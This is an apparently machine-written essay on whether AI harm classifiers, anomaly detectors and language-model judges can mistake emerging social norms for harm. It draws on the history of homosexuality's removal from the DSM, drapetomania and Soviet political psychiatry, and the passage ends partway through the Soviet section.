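# When Harm and Anomaly Classifiers in AI Systems Treat Emerging Social Norms as Disorder

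## What does it mean to mistake a new social norm for a harm?

Ideas about acceptable behaviour change, and the institutions that classify behaviour as healthy or sick, or safe or dangerous, are sometimes slow to follow. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) until 1973. To pathologize a behaviour or identity is to classify it as a disorder or harm because it is unusual. Software now does much of this classification. Social media platforms use programs to score posts and accounts for harm, AI companies run similar programs alongside their chatbots, and people ask chatbots whether something they do is normal, worrying or wrong.

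The questions are whether these systems can repeat the psychiatrists' mistake, how often they already do, and how anyone could notice in time. The opposite mistake matters as much. People can present a harmful practice as a new norm, and a platform or profession may accept it for fear of seeming backward.

### Norms, and norms that are still forming

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm depends on two expectations. People expect others to follow the rule, and they believe that others expect them to follow it too and may punish them if they don't. They must also know the rule and the situations it applies to, and prefer to follow it only if these expectations hold. Bicchieri gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a shared habit that is not a social norm, because people do it whether or not they think others do.

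That condition separates social norms from moral ones. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) points out that "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, while "I killed the prisoners because my fellow soldiers did" is not. The condition also explains why social norms can change quickly, as they did with smoking and sex, since beliefs about other people can shift much faster than deeply held values.

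Those beliefs can also be wrong. When researchers asked landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s whether they would rent to an unmarried couple, all of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A rule can still look like the majority view after most people have privately dropped it. The definition also includes harmful norms, such as honour killing in some communities.

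A norm is emerging when a growing minority treats a practice as acceptable or required and most people do not yet. Bicchieri's two expectations, that others follow the rule and that others think one should, hold within the minority but not outside it. The new rule can permit a behaviour or prohibit it. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of twelve everyday behaviours in 22 societies with ratings from twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies, and listening to music on headphones in nearly all. Flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most.

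### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many committed people it takes to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and ran ten separate groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, randomly paired members saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name.

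The researchers then added confederates who kept pushing a different name. In each of five trials, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. The old name survived in all the groups with smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% won over everyone. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

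It would be a mistake to apply the 25% figure outside the laboratory, as Centola and colleagues themselves warn. A name for a face is what Bicchieri calls a convention, because everyone wants to match and nobody cares which name is chosen. Real norms also involve people's interests, feelings and often religion. The team's mathematical model suggests that a bias towards the old convention would raise the threshold only a little, but they did not test this on people. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites other estimates ranging from 0.3% for some linguistic, political and social changes to 30–40% for gender representation in leadership. The threshold probably depends on the population. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a group predict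 its tipping point.

The share of people who do something today is a poor guide to whether it will become the norm. A practice at 5% may be dying out or may be close to taking over. Taking over doesn't prove that a practice is harmless, either. The confederates in Centola and colleagues' experiment won by persistence, and anyone who can organise a persistent group could use the same mechanism. Centola and colleagues mention the Chinese government's use of paid commenters, and they list the acceptability of bullying in teenage chat groups among the things that a small fraction of members might shift.

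### Unusual, disapproved of, disordered, harmful

Arguments about new behaviour mix up four properties. A behaviour is unusual if few people do it, and disapproved of if people think it wrong or improper. It is disordered if it comes from something in the person that does not work as it should. It is harmful if it leaves someone worse off. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes that the word "normal" covers both the typical and "that which functions in accordance with its design", which is one reason the unusual and the disordered are easy to confuse. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives a workable list of types of harm: physical, emotional, relational and financial. The list is based on interviews with 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content policy and mental health.

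Each property can occur without the other three:

- **Unusual only:** checking one's e-mail from a hotel computer in a distant country. It is rare for that account, and that is all.
- **Disapproved of only:** swearing among friends. It is common, it is no sign of illness and it hurts nobody present, yet plenty of people object to it.
- **Disordered only:** short-sightedness. The eye does not focus properly, but the condition is very common, nobody disapproves of it, and with glasses it does next to no damage. (Psychiatric definitions of disorder usually also require distress or impairment, so a clean mental example is harder to find.)
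- **Harmful only:** an occasional smoker lighting a cigarette in a shared office in 1955. It was usual, accepted and no symptom of anything, and it was bad for everyone's lungs.

People do not separate what is common from what is good very well. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) split 92 people into three groups and asked them about twenty items, such as hours of television watched per day. One group estimated the average amount, another the ideal, and the third the "normal" amount. For television, the estimated average was four hours, but the normal amount was about three. For 70% of the items, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. So in everyday use, "abnormal" already implies some disapproval.

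In practice, people also tend to disapprove of behaviour they think is rare. Across 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing in a library or kissing in a job interview, Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between how common people thought a behaviour was and how appropriate they rated it. Part of this correlation arises because people avoid what others frown on. But the researchers also see signs that people infer a behaviour is wrong because hardly anyone does it.

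Specialists have made the same mistake. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reviews experiments on "purity" violations, such as eating pizza off a corpse, which psychologists had used to argue that people judge impurity differently from harm. Many of the impure acts were simply weirder and less serious than the harmful ones, and when studies controlled for this, the difference in how people thought about them disappeared. Disgust adds to the problem. The four experiments in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* found that people judge those with off-putting habits to have worse moral character.

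### Three kinds of system

Computers come into this in three ways, and the differences between them matter for what can go wrong.

A **harm classifier** starts from a written definition of a harm, such as "encouragement of self-harm". Annotators, who are people or increasingly other models, label many examples as inside or outside the definition. The program learns which features go with which label, then gives every new item a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system removes the item, limits its reach, or passes it to a human moderator. Scheuerman and colleagues recount that platforms turned to such programs when their communities grew too large for people to read everything. Platforms still use them alongside paid staff and volunteers, though Scheuerman and colleagues describe automated moderation as weak on cultural nuance. Chatbot companies also use harm classifiers to screen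 the user's message before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it.

The scores often have medical-sounding names, especially "toxicity". Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023), in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, argue that this vocabulary often sidesteps the hardest problems of democratic governance. A toxicity score depends on a definition somebody chose and labels somebody applied, even though it looks like a laboratory value.

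An **anomaly detector** builds a statistical model of ordinary data, estimates how probable each new item is under that model, and flags the improbable ones. It needs no definition of harm and usually no labels. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) lists card payments, logins and company networks among the everyday uses of these detectors. Platforms can also use them to find accounts that behave unlike ordinary users, and chatbot companies can use them to spot strange patterns of use.

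Ruff and colleagues also describe a distinction that some researchers draw between three kinds of improbable item. If the ordinary data are cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different population, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a *new* breed is a novelty. The right response to a novelty is to update the model to the "new normal". An emerging social norm is a novelty in this sense. But according to the review, the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. The detector only flags an item as improbable, so a person has to work out which kind it is.

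A **language model acting as judge** receives an item with a question or a written policy and gives a verdict in words. *From Town Square to Twitter Feed*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, describes a test of moderation tools on nearly a million artificial sentences. Some of the tools were dedicated filters with a confidence level or a toxicity score. Others were general models such as GPT, which the testers asked whether a sentence was hateful. Companies use models as judges on platforms and around chatbots, where one model checks another's answers. Chatbots also make this kind of judgment in ordinary conversation. When someone asks one whether it is healthy to live apart from a spouse, the reply contains a classification, though no one has written a definition or set a threshold.

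Where does such a verdict come from? Partly from the policy, if there is one, and otherwise from whatever the model absorbed in training, which includes human habits of mixing the average with the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, put Bear and Knobe's kind of question to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They asked for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories the spontaneous number lay on the ideal side of the average. I would not lean on that count, because

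 many of the spontaneous numbers sat around three whatever the question was (3.7 calories a day, against an average of 2,400), and a habit of naming small numbers would produce much the same pattern. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers invented a hobby, "glubbing", and gave the model a hundred people's weekly hours with a grade for each. The model reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous number shifted towards the better grades.

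### Two ways to be wrong

Any system that flags some items and leaves others alone can make two errors.

| | The system flags it | The system leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The item is harmless** | False positive: a post about recovering from anorexia disappears | Correct |
| **The item is harmful** | Correct | False negative: a post that praises starvation stays up |

Both errors hurt people, as moderation of online eating-disorder communities shows. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) describes online communities as a vital source of emotional support, but also reports that some glorify self-harm and use coded language and deliberate misspellings to evade moderators. Scheuerman and colleagues note that therapeutic posts can be hard to tell from promotional ones. Moderators who remove too much cut recovering patients off from people who understand the illness, while those who remove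 too little leave young teenagers exposed to tips on how to eat less.

A system mistakes a new norm for a harm when it flags a harmless practice because the practice is unfamiliar, or because the people who wrote the definition and the labels disapproved of it. This is only one kind of false positive. A filter that blocks a gardening post because it contains the word "kill" also produces a false positive, but the cause is the word rather than a judgment about gardening. The opposite error is a false negative, in which a harmful practice passes because people have grown used to it or because its defenders have successfully described it as a change in custom.

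Using the table also requires knowing which row an item belongs in, and people disagree about that when a norm is emerging. If a psychiatrist in 1970 diagnosed a man with a mental disorder because he was gay, an audit against the manual of the day would have counted the diagnosis as correct. Similarly, an audit against the standards of 1955 would have found smoking in the office acceptable.

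## Why was homosexuality a psychiatric diagnosis, and how was it removed?

The second edition of the DSM, published in 1968, listed homosexuality among the "sexual deviations", next to fetishism and voyeurism. *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), the American Psychiatric Association document that later changed the entry, quotes the section's wording. The section covered people attracted mainly to "objects other than people of the opposite sex" and gave homosexuality no definition of its own. Patients could be diagnosed solely for departing from heterosexuality, even if they were not unhappy and functioned well at work and with other people.

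### Disease, arrested development or left-handedness

Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, sorts theories of homosexuality into three groups. Theories of pathology treat it as a disease with a cause, such as hormones before birth or a bad upbringing. Theories of immaturity treat it as a phase that most people outgrow. Theories of normal variation treat it as a natural difference that a minority of people have, like left-handedness.

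In 1886, the German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing made an influential medical case that homosexuality was a disorder. He regarded sexual behaviour that could not produce children, including masturbation, as a sign of "degeneration", or progressive mental decline, a theory scientists have since discarded. Magnus Hirschfeld, another German psychiatrist, who was openly gay, argued that homosexuality was a normal variation. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, disagreed with both. He thought that everyone is born with bisexual tendencies and that homosexuality in an adult was arrested development. But he wrote that it "cannot be classified as an illness", and he doubted that therapy could change it.

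The American psychoanalysts who came after Freud were less tolerant of homosexuality than he was. Following Sandor Rado, a Hungarian émigré, they held that heterosexuality is the only biological norm and that homosexuality is a phobic avoidance of the other sex caused by inadequate parenting. Their ideas strongly influenced American psychiatry when the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published the first DSM in 1952. That edition listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the 1968 edition reclassified it as a sexual deviation.

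The diagnosis lasted partly because it was more humane than the usual alternatives, which were to treat homosexuality as a sin or a crime. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, note that some psychiatrists thought their profession was being progressive by calling it a disorder instead. According to Drescher, some early gay organisations accepted the illness model for much the same reason.

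### Two studies of different men

Irving Bieber, a New York psychoanalyst, and his colleagues provided statistics to support the view that homosexuality was a pathology. Bieber's *Homosexuality* (1962) compares homosexual with heterosexual patients, using questionnaires that 77 psychiatrists answered, according to an article from EBSCO. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had already sought out men whom psychiatrists rarely met, and she reported her findings in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957).

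| | Bieber | Hooker |
|---|---|---|
| **Homosexual men** | 106, all in psychoanalysis | 30, none in therapy |
| **Comparison group** | 100 heterosexual men, also in psychoanalysis | 30 heterosexual men, none in therapy, matched for age, IQ and education |
| **Source of the data** | Psychoanalysts' answers about their patients | Personality tests |
| **Did the assessors know who was gay?** | Yes | Not when they rated the inkblot tests |

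A study of patients can make gay men in general seem ill, because men with psychological problems are more likely to see an analyst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 gay men and 10% of them have serious psychological problems. Half of the men with problems see an analyst, as do 2% of the rest. The analysts then see 50 men with serious problems and 18 without, so nearly three quarters of their gay patients have serious problems. That count is correct, but if the analysts conclude that the same share of all the city's gay men have serious problems, their estimate is about seven times too high.

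The same arithmetic applies to heterosexual patients. Bieber found "pathologic dependency" in most of them, as well as in most of the homosexual patients, yet no analyst concluded that heterosexuality was a disease. Analysts knew plenty of healthy heterosexuals, including their own colleagues. They had far fewer chances to recognise a healthy gay man, because a gay man who was doing well had strong reasons to hide that he was gay.

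Bieber compared gay patients with straight patients. That comparison can show how the two groups differ, but it gives no information about gay men who never became patients. The gay patients probably differed from those men in other ways. Some gay men went to psychiatrists because they wanted to change their orientation, and others because a court or their family had sent them.

The analysts who answered the questionnaires were hardly neutral either. Bieber wrote that all psychoanalytic theories assume adult homosexuality to be pathological, and the analysts' answers typically described the family that psychoanalytic theory predicted, with a mother who clung to her son and a cold or hostile father. A few mothers were detached and a few fathers were overprotective, but Bieber classed these relationships as pathological too, so it is hard to imagine a family that would have been evidence against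 the theory. Even a real pattern would not have shown that the sons were ill, because a father may turn cold towards a boy who already seems different, and a trait can have an unhappy origin without being a disorder.

Bieber also reported that a quarter of the homosexual patients had become heterosexual in treatment. Drescher writes that the profession broadly accepted such claims of cure, although nobody had meaningfully verified them.

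### Hooker's blind test

Molldrem (2021), in *Beyond the Depathologization of Homosexuality*, recounts that Hooker's student Sam From introduced her to gay life in Los Angeles in 1943 and convinced her to study it. He also put her in touch with the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, whose members volunteered for the study and brought their friends.

Her main instrument was the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. She chose it partly because clinicians were using it to diagnose homosexuality. She removed all identifying information except age from the 60 records, put them in random order and gave them to two Rorschach experts, who rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted). One expert rated 22 of the gay men and 23 of the heterosexual men as average or better, and the other rated 22 and 19 that way.

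Hooker then showed the experts the records in matched pairs and asked which man in each pair was gay. "These are so similar that you are out to skin us alive," one of them complained. Of the 30 pairs, one expert got 17 right and another got 18, when guessing would give about 15.

A third expert rated stories that the men had made up about pictures. This part was not really blind, since nearly all the gay men told at least one openly gay story, but the ratings of the two groups again did not differ significantly. One man's record, which the expert called "schizophrenic like I am an aviator", struck this expert as heterosexual until the last story.

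The study has weaknesses, most of which Hooker discussed herself. The sample was small and not random. She dropped men who seemed considerably disturbed, five from each group, so her figures don't show how common disturbance was among gay men in general. The two Rorschach experts gave the same rating in only 19 of the 60 cases, though they differed by just one step in another 23. A man might also do well on the inkblot test and still have a problem confined to his sexual life.

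These weaknesses matter less than they might seem to, because Hooker was testing a claim about every gay man. She quotes a 1955 report by a group of American psychiatrists, which stated that homosexual behaviour that persists in an adult is a symptom of severe emotional disorder. One well-adjusted gay man is enough to refute that claim. As Hooker wrote, "All we need is a single case in which the answer is negative." Picking well-adjusted men would ruin a study of averages, but it is a sensible way to look for a counterexample.

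Bieber knew of Hooker's study and accepted that her experts were competent, but their result contradicted his own, so he suspected that the tests could not tell the two groups apart. This was a fair doubt about inkblots, but if the test could not detect homosexuality, clinicians should not have been using it for that purpose. The doubt also did not affect Hooker's observation that the men she had met held jobs and lived ordinary lives.

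Bieber had a stronger argument against Alfred Kinsey, whose surveys of thousands of people outside clinics had found that 37% of American men had had some homosexual experience. Bieber replied that most New Yorkers catch a cold over a given period, and a cold is still an illness. He was right that a common condition can still be a disorder, and short-sightedness is another example. Kinsey's numbers therefore couldn't establish that homosexuality was healthy, even if they showed that it was not rare. Later researchers revised some of those numbers sharply downwards.

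### From disruption to a hearing

Research alone did not persuade the APA to remove the diagnosis. Its 1968 manual still listed homosexuality as a disorder eleven years after Hooker's paper, and Drescher writes that American psychiatry mostly ignored the work of sex researchers. Then gay activists began showing up at psychiatrists' meetings.

*Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (Bayer, 1987) gives the fullest account. In May 1970, at the APA's annual meeting in San Francisco, protesters interrupted a psychiatrist's paper on aversive conditioning, a treatment that tries to suppress a desire by pairing it with something unpleasant. They shouted "torture" and demanded the floor, saying, "We've listened to you, now you listen to us." The session collapsed. Some psychiatrists wanted their air fares back, and one called for the police to shoot the protesters.

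Kent Robinson, a psychiatrist who sympathised with the activists, then warned the programme committee that they would disrupt the entire next meeting unless they got a panel of their own. The chair quickly agreed. The title of the 1971 panel, "Lifestyles of Non-Patient Homosexuals", was itself a criticism of Bieber's method. The activists disrupted the meeting anyway. Frank Kameny, an astronomer who had lost a government job because he was gay, seized a microphone at a formal session and declared war on psychiatry. Others threatened to tear down a stand advertising equipment for aversive conditioning, and the organisers had it removed.

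The 1972 meeting in Dallas was calmer. The activists had a booth, some foundation money and a place on the official programme. Their panel included a psychiatrist who wore a rubber mask and appeared as "Dr. H. Anonymous". He began, "I am a homosexual. I am a psychiatrist," and told the audience that more than two hundred other gay psychiatrists were attending the convention. He was John Fryer, who had been forced out of his training post at the University of Pennsylvania when it became known that he was gay, according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019). He did not reveal his identity for another 22 years.

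Fryer explained why his colleagues had never met people like him. He said gay psychiatrists would speak openly only if they had little to lose, and "if you have little to lose, you won't be listened ...". Bieber's sampling problem also existed within the profession. The two hundred working doctors who sat in the audience every year were counterexamples to the theory that homosexuality was a severe disorder, but they didn't say so because they feared what the diagnosis would do to their careers.

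### Spitzer's criterion

Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, was on the APA committee responsible for the list of diagnoses. Columbia Magazine quotes him as recalling that at first he and most of the field "took it for granted" that homosexuality was a very severe illness. Zachar and Kendler report that he went to a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists, heard their stories and decided he wanted to help them.

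Robert Spitzer asked what the conditions in the manual had in common, without trying to settle whether homosexuality was a good thing or where it came from. In his June 1973 proposal, he concluded that a mental disorder must either regularly cause the person distress or regularly go with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were content with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify.

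Spitzer argued that gay people were not ill just because they failed to function heterosexually, which most psychiatrists considered the best way to function. If falling short of an ideal made someone ill, he said, the manual would also need entries for celibacy, religious fanaticism, racism, male chauvinism and vegetarianism. The argument is good because it shows that psychiatrists were holding gay people to a standard they applied to nobody else.

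The proposal conceded a lot to its opponents. It stated that the change would not mean that homosexuality was "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality, and predicted that activists would wrongly say it did. It also asserted, as something hardly anyone could dispute, that modern treatment could change the orientation of many gay people who wanted to change. A psychiatrist could accept the proposal and still believe that homosexuality was a misfortune, or continue to treat it.

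Spitzer developed the criterion because of this one dispute, so it was to some degree tailored to it. He admitted that some of the other sexual deviations, such as mild voyeurism, might not meet it either. The APA left those in the manual and printed a footnote conceding that the general definition of sexual deviation no longer matched the reasoning behind the change. But a definition can be sound even if someone had a motive for looking for it, and this one fitted nearly everything else on the list. The APA kept distress and impairment as tests when it prepared the next edition.

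### The board and the ballot

A regional branch of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) in northern New England passed a resolution to remove the diagnosis in March 1973, and the APA's Assembly approved the change in November. Drescher writes that Spitzer's own committee agreed with him, while Zachar and Kendler write that he expected to lose there and went around it. On 15 December 1973 the Board of Trustees voted for the change by 13 to 0, with two abstentions and four members absent, according to Time's *An Instant Cure*. That month the board also approved the *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973), in which the APA deplored discrimination against gay people in jobs and housing.

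Bieber and Charles Socarides, another psychoanalyst, collected 234 signatures and forced a referendum, the first time in the association's 129 years that its members had voted on a decision of the board. In the spring of 1974, members backed the board by 5,854 votes to 3,810, with 367 abstentions (58% in favour, counting abstentions), according to the American Psychiatric Association Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum*. Socarides later claimed that only a quarter of eligible members had voted, but turnout was about 56%, based on the 17,910 eligible voters that Kihss (1974) reported in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* in The New York Times.

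He had a better complaint about a campaign letter that members received shortly before the vote, urging them to uphold the board's decision. All three candidates for the APA presidency and two vice-presidents had signed it. The letter did not mention that the National Gay Task Force, an activist group, had conceived it and raised $3,000 to print and post it. Judd Marmor, a signatory who won the presidency, said the letter represented the signers' own views but conceded that it would have been "more correct" for the group to identify itself.

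### Does a vote make it politics?

Socarides called the board's ruling "the medical hoax of the century", and for decades critics of psychiatry have asked how a majority vote can abolish an illness. The Harvard Crimson (1973) reported two days after the vote that APA leaders insisted pressure from gay groups had played no part. In the same article, Harvard's chief of student psychiatry praised the decision and credited the pressure. He was surely right about the pressure, since Bayer describes organisers who gave in to threats, and opponents who stayed away from the 1971 panel or sat through it in silence.

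The fact that the change was put to a vote is a weak objection to it. Opponents of the change demanded the referendum, and some of the board's supporters argued that members should not decide a scientific classification by ballot. Zachar and Kendler compare the case with the astronomers' vote in 2006 that Pluto is not a planet. In both disputes the facts left room for more than one classification, somebody had to choose, and the losers objected mainly that the wrong experts had chosen. The comparison shows that voting on how to classify something is different from voting on the facts, but it is limited because a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike Pluto's classification, can lead to people losing their jobs.

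A stronger reply is that anyone who rejects the removal because it lacked scientific rigour should reject the original listing for the same reason. When the first manual appeared in 1952, Krafft-Ebing's theory of degeneration had already collapsed. Psychiatrists had case reports on patients and some studies of prisoners, but no stated criterion that homosexuality met. Bieber's study came ten years later. The manual recorded what psychiatrists then considered a disorder, which is also a kind of majority opinion, although they hadn't voted on it.

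This reply defends the result better than the process. Threats and an undisclosed sponsor are bad ways to settle a medical question, and the same methods could have served a worse cause. The vote also didn't show that most psychiatrists had changed their minds. Time's *Sick Again?* describes a survey about four years later in which 69% of the psychiatrists who answered still considered homosexuality usually pathological, and 18% disagreed. The survey counted the first 2,500 replies to 10,000 questionnaires, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Even so, many members seem to have accepted the new rule without accepting what activists took it to mean.

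The main research was in print by 1957 but had not kept the diagnosis out of the 1968 manual. The diagnosis was removed three and a half years after the first disruption, so protest probably explains the timing. Protest also forced psychiatrists to listen to gay people who were not their patients. The evidence that the change was correct came from the research, which had shown that the claim about all gay men was false. Spitzer's definition then gave psychiatrists who still disagreed about homosexuality a position they could share. Younger and more socially minded members were also winning office in the APA, and the analysts were losing influence. Drescher considers gay activism the most important catalyst, and that seems right for the timing, but I'm less sure that protest would have succeeded if Hooker and Kinsey had found the opposite.

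### What stayed in the manual until 1987

In 1973, the board replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were troubled by their attraction to their own sex or wanted to change it. Drescher points out that this diagnosis gave therapists a continued justification for trying to make gay people straight. In 1980, the third edition of the DSM replaced it with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", where "ego-dystonic" means at odds with how a person wants to be.

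The new diagnosis followed from Spitzer's criterion, since these patients were distressed. But the criterion doesn't take into account where the distress comes from. A man may be miserable about being gay because his family has thrown him out and he might lose his job. The diagnosis then treats a problem other people are causing as a disorder in him. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height, or people of colour who were unhappy about their race, also had a mental disorder. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), Spitzer called the 1973 change a compromise and argued that the remaining dispute was over a value judgment about heterosexuality.

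The APA dropped ego-dystonic homosexuality in 1987, and the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its classification of diseases in 1990. Other institutions had based rules on the old diagnosis, and not all of them revised those rules when the psychiatrists did. As late as 1989, according to Psychiatric News, the United States government was refusing entry to gay people on the grounds that they were mentally ill.

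## In which other cases were dissent or difference diagnosed as illness?

Gay activists in the United States eventually got a hearing from the psychiatrists who had classified them as ill. Enslaved people had no such chance in 1851, when a doctor in New Orleans declared that running away was a disease. When Soviet dissidents argued with the authorities, psychiatrists could count their arguments as symptoms. The World Health Organization (WHO), by contrast, published a draft and invited comments before it moved transgender identities out of its list of mental disorders in 2018.

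### A disease of running away

Samuel Cartwright, a New Orleans doctor, coined the word "drapetomania" in a report to the Louisiana Medical Association, according to *Slavery and Disability Discourse*, an article from the African American Intellectual History Society. The word comes from the Greek for "runaway slave" and "madness". In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright gave the disease a single diagnostic symptom, "the absconding from service". He admitted that medical authorities had never heard of it, but said that planters and overseers knew the symptom well, so the diagnosis began as a complaint by slaveholders about the people they enslaved.

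Cartwright relied on the Bible, which he read as making Black people naturally submissive, and on what he had seen along the border between slave and free states. He offered no case histories or figures. He wrote that masters there lost slaves if they treated them almost as equals, or if they beat them in anger or kept them short of food, and that masters who avoided both mistakes lost nobody. He therefore advised owners to provide enough food, firewood and a house for each family, to forbid visits at night, and to whip anyone who became sulky "without cause".

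In half of this theory, people run away because of hunger and beatings, which are ordinary reasons to leave, and Cartwright's own remedy was for the master to end them. In the other half, the supposed illness is a wish to be treated as an equal. Cartwright never considered that someone with enough to eat might still want to be free, though six years earlier Frederick Douglass had published his reasons for escaping slavery in Maryland.

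Cartwright described a second disease, "dysaesthesia aethiopica", which overseers called "rascality". Its signs included careless work, broken tools and indifference to punishment. Northern doctors had noticed the same behaviour and blamed slavery for it. Cartwright replied, again without giving numbers, that the disease was far more common among free Black people, and that nearly all of them had it unless a white person directed them.

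Drapetomania did reach a medical audience, though people often overstate how widely doctors accepted it. Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005) says Cartwright's paper appeared in the *New Orleans Medical and Surgical Journal*, a reputable publication, and UNC Libraries' *Etiology and Genetics* lists a version in a Georgia medical monthly in 1854. An 1852 journal notice, *Dr. Samuel A. Cartwright*, called him one of the most eminent physicians of the South, but also reported a dispute over whether he had passed a catheter into a patient's Fallopian tube. The conference abstract *Running away from Drapetomania* argues that historians should not dismiss him as a quack, because he used the statistics and anatomy of his day and helped shape Southern ideas about race.

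But the publication of an idea does not show that doctors used it. Many physicians believed that race affected disease but did not consider escape a disease, and some found the notion ridiculous. In *Dr. Cartwright on "Drapetomania"*, an editorial of December 1854, a medical editor near the Great Lakes pretended to regret that he could not observe such patients in bed, since they had "an obstinate propensity to travel northward". He added that the symptoms vanished once the patient had crossed the lakes into Canada, where slavery was illegal. He compared the disease to truancy among schoolboys, for which whipping was also the traditional cure.

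American psychiatry had no official manual when drapetomania was proposed as a diagnosis in 1851, so no vote was ever needed to remove it. The diagnosis no longer applied to anyone after the United States abolished slavery in 1865.

### How "sluggish schizophrenia" grew

Schizophrenia is a severe mental illness that usually involves hallucinations, delusions or disordered thinking. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the most powerful psychiatrist in the Soviet Union from the 1960s, taught that it also has a "sluggish" form, which develops slowly and may never produce any of these symptoms. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes its signs as mostly indirect, such as minor personality changes. In the same decades, Western psychiatrists were narrowing the diagnosis to severe cases.

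The idea drew on earlier, respected psychiatric work. According to *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies*, researchers in Moscow had studied mild schizophrenia since 1924. Schacht (2023), in *By any Other Name …*, traces Snezhnevsky's version partly to "latent schizophrenia", a concept of the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler. Bleuler's concept was retrospective, in that a doctor could look for earlier, milder signs once a patient had become psychotic. Snezhnevsky's category could describe the beginning of an illness, but also a condition that stayed mild permanently.

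That change made the diagnosis almost impossible to refute. Most odd people never become psychotic, even if most people who become psychotic were odd beforehand, so a doctor who predicts psychosis can turn out to be wrong. But if the diagnosis is of an illness that may stay mild for ever, a patient who remains well fits it too.

Schacht compares three versions of the entry for latent schizophrenia in the ninth edition of the WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). The WHO's English and Russian texts of 1977 match, but the edition that the Soviet health ministry issued to its doctors in 1983 differs from both.

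| | WHO, 1977 | Soviet health ministry, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Latent | Latent, sluggish, mildly progressive |
| **Warning that experts cannot agree on a description** | Yes | Removed |
| **Advice against general use** | Yes | Removed |
| **Signs** | Eccentric behaviour and unusual emotions, with no definite sign of schizophrenia | Eccentric behaviour and unusual emotions, plus disturbances resembling neurosis or psychopathy and "paranoial" ones, any of which may come and go |
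| **Numbered subtypes** | None | Five, four of them "sluggish" |

A Soviet doctor who read only the 1983 edition would have thought that the WHO endorsed sluggish schizophrenia. The added word "paranoial" also mattered. A 1970 Soviet instruction applied it to patients who pursued a "just" cause, wrote endless complaints, filed their correspondence pedantically and kept detailed diaries. Psychiatrists elsewhere also recognise people who complain compulsively. But Schacht points out that Soviet dissidents protested mainly by writing letters of complaint, so the description fitted them whether or not they were ill.

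Other symptoms referred to politics directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* quotes the scientific director of an American delegation that visited in 1989, who said doctors had diagnosed political activists on the basis of "delusions of reformism" or "anti-Soviet thoughts". Psychiatric News' *'Hyperdiagnosis' Found Pervasive* gives two more examples from the delegation's report that doctors had treated as signs of psychopathy. One was "unitary activity", meaning strong commitment to a single cause such as political reform. The other was an "inability to live in society without being subjected to arrest for his behavior", which the police could produce by arresting someone.

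### From arrest to diagnosis

Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* describes the usual procedure for confining Soviet dissidents as mentally ill. The police or the KGB arrested a dissident for anti-Soviet agitation or for slandering the state. Psychiatrists, often at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, then found the prisoner unfit for trial, and a court sent him to a special psychiatric hospital run by the interior ministry. The authorities did not have to prove a case, the hospital could control the prisoner with drugs, and his confinement had no fixed end. For many years before 1986, human rights groups knew of 200 to 300 political prisoners in psychiatric detention at any one time. *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) puts the total number of dissenters confined this way in the thousands.

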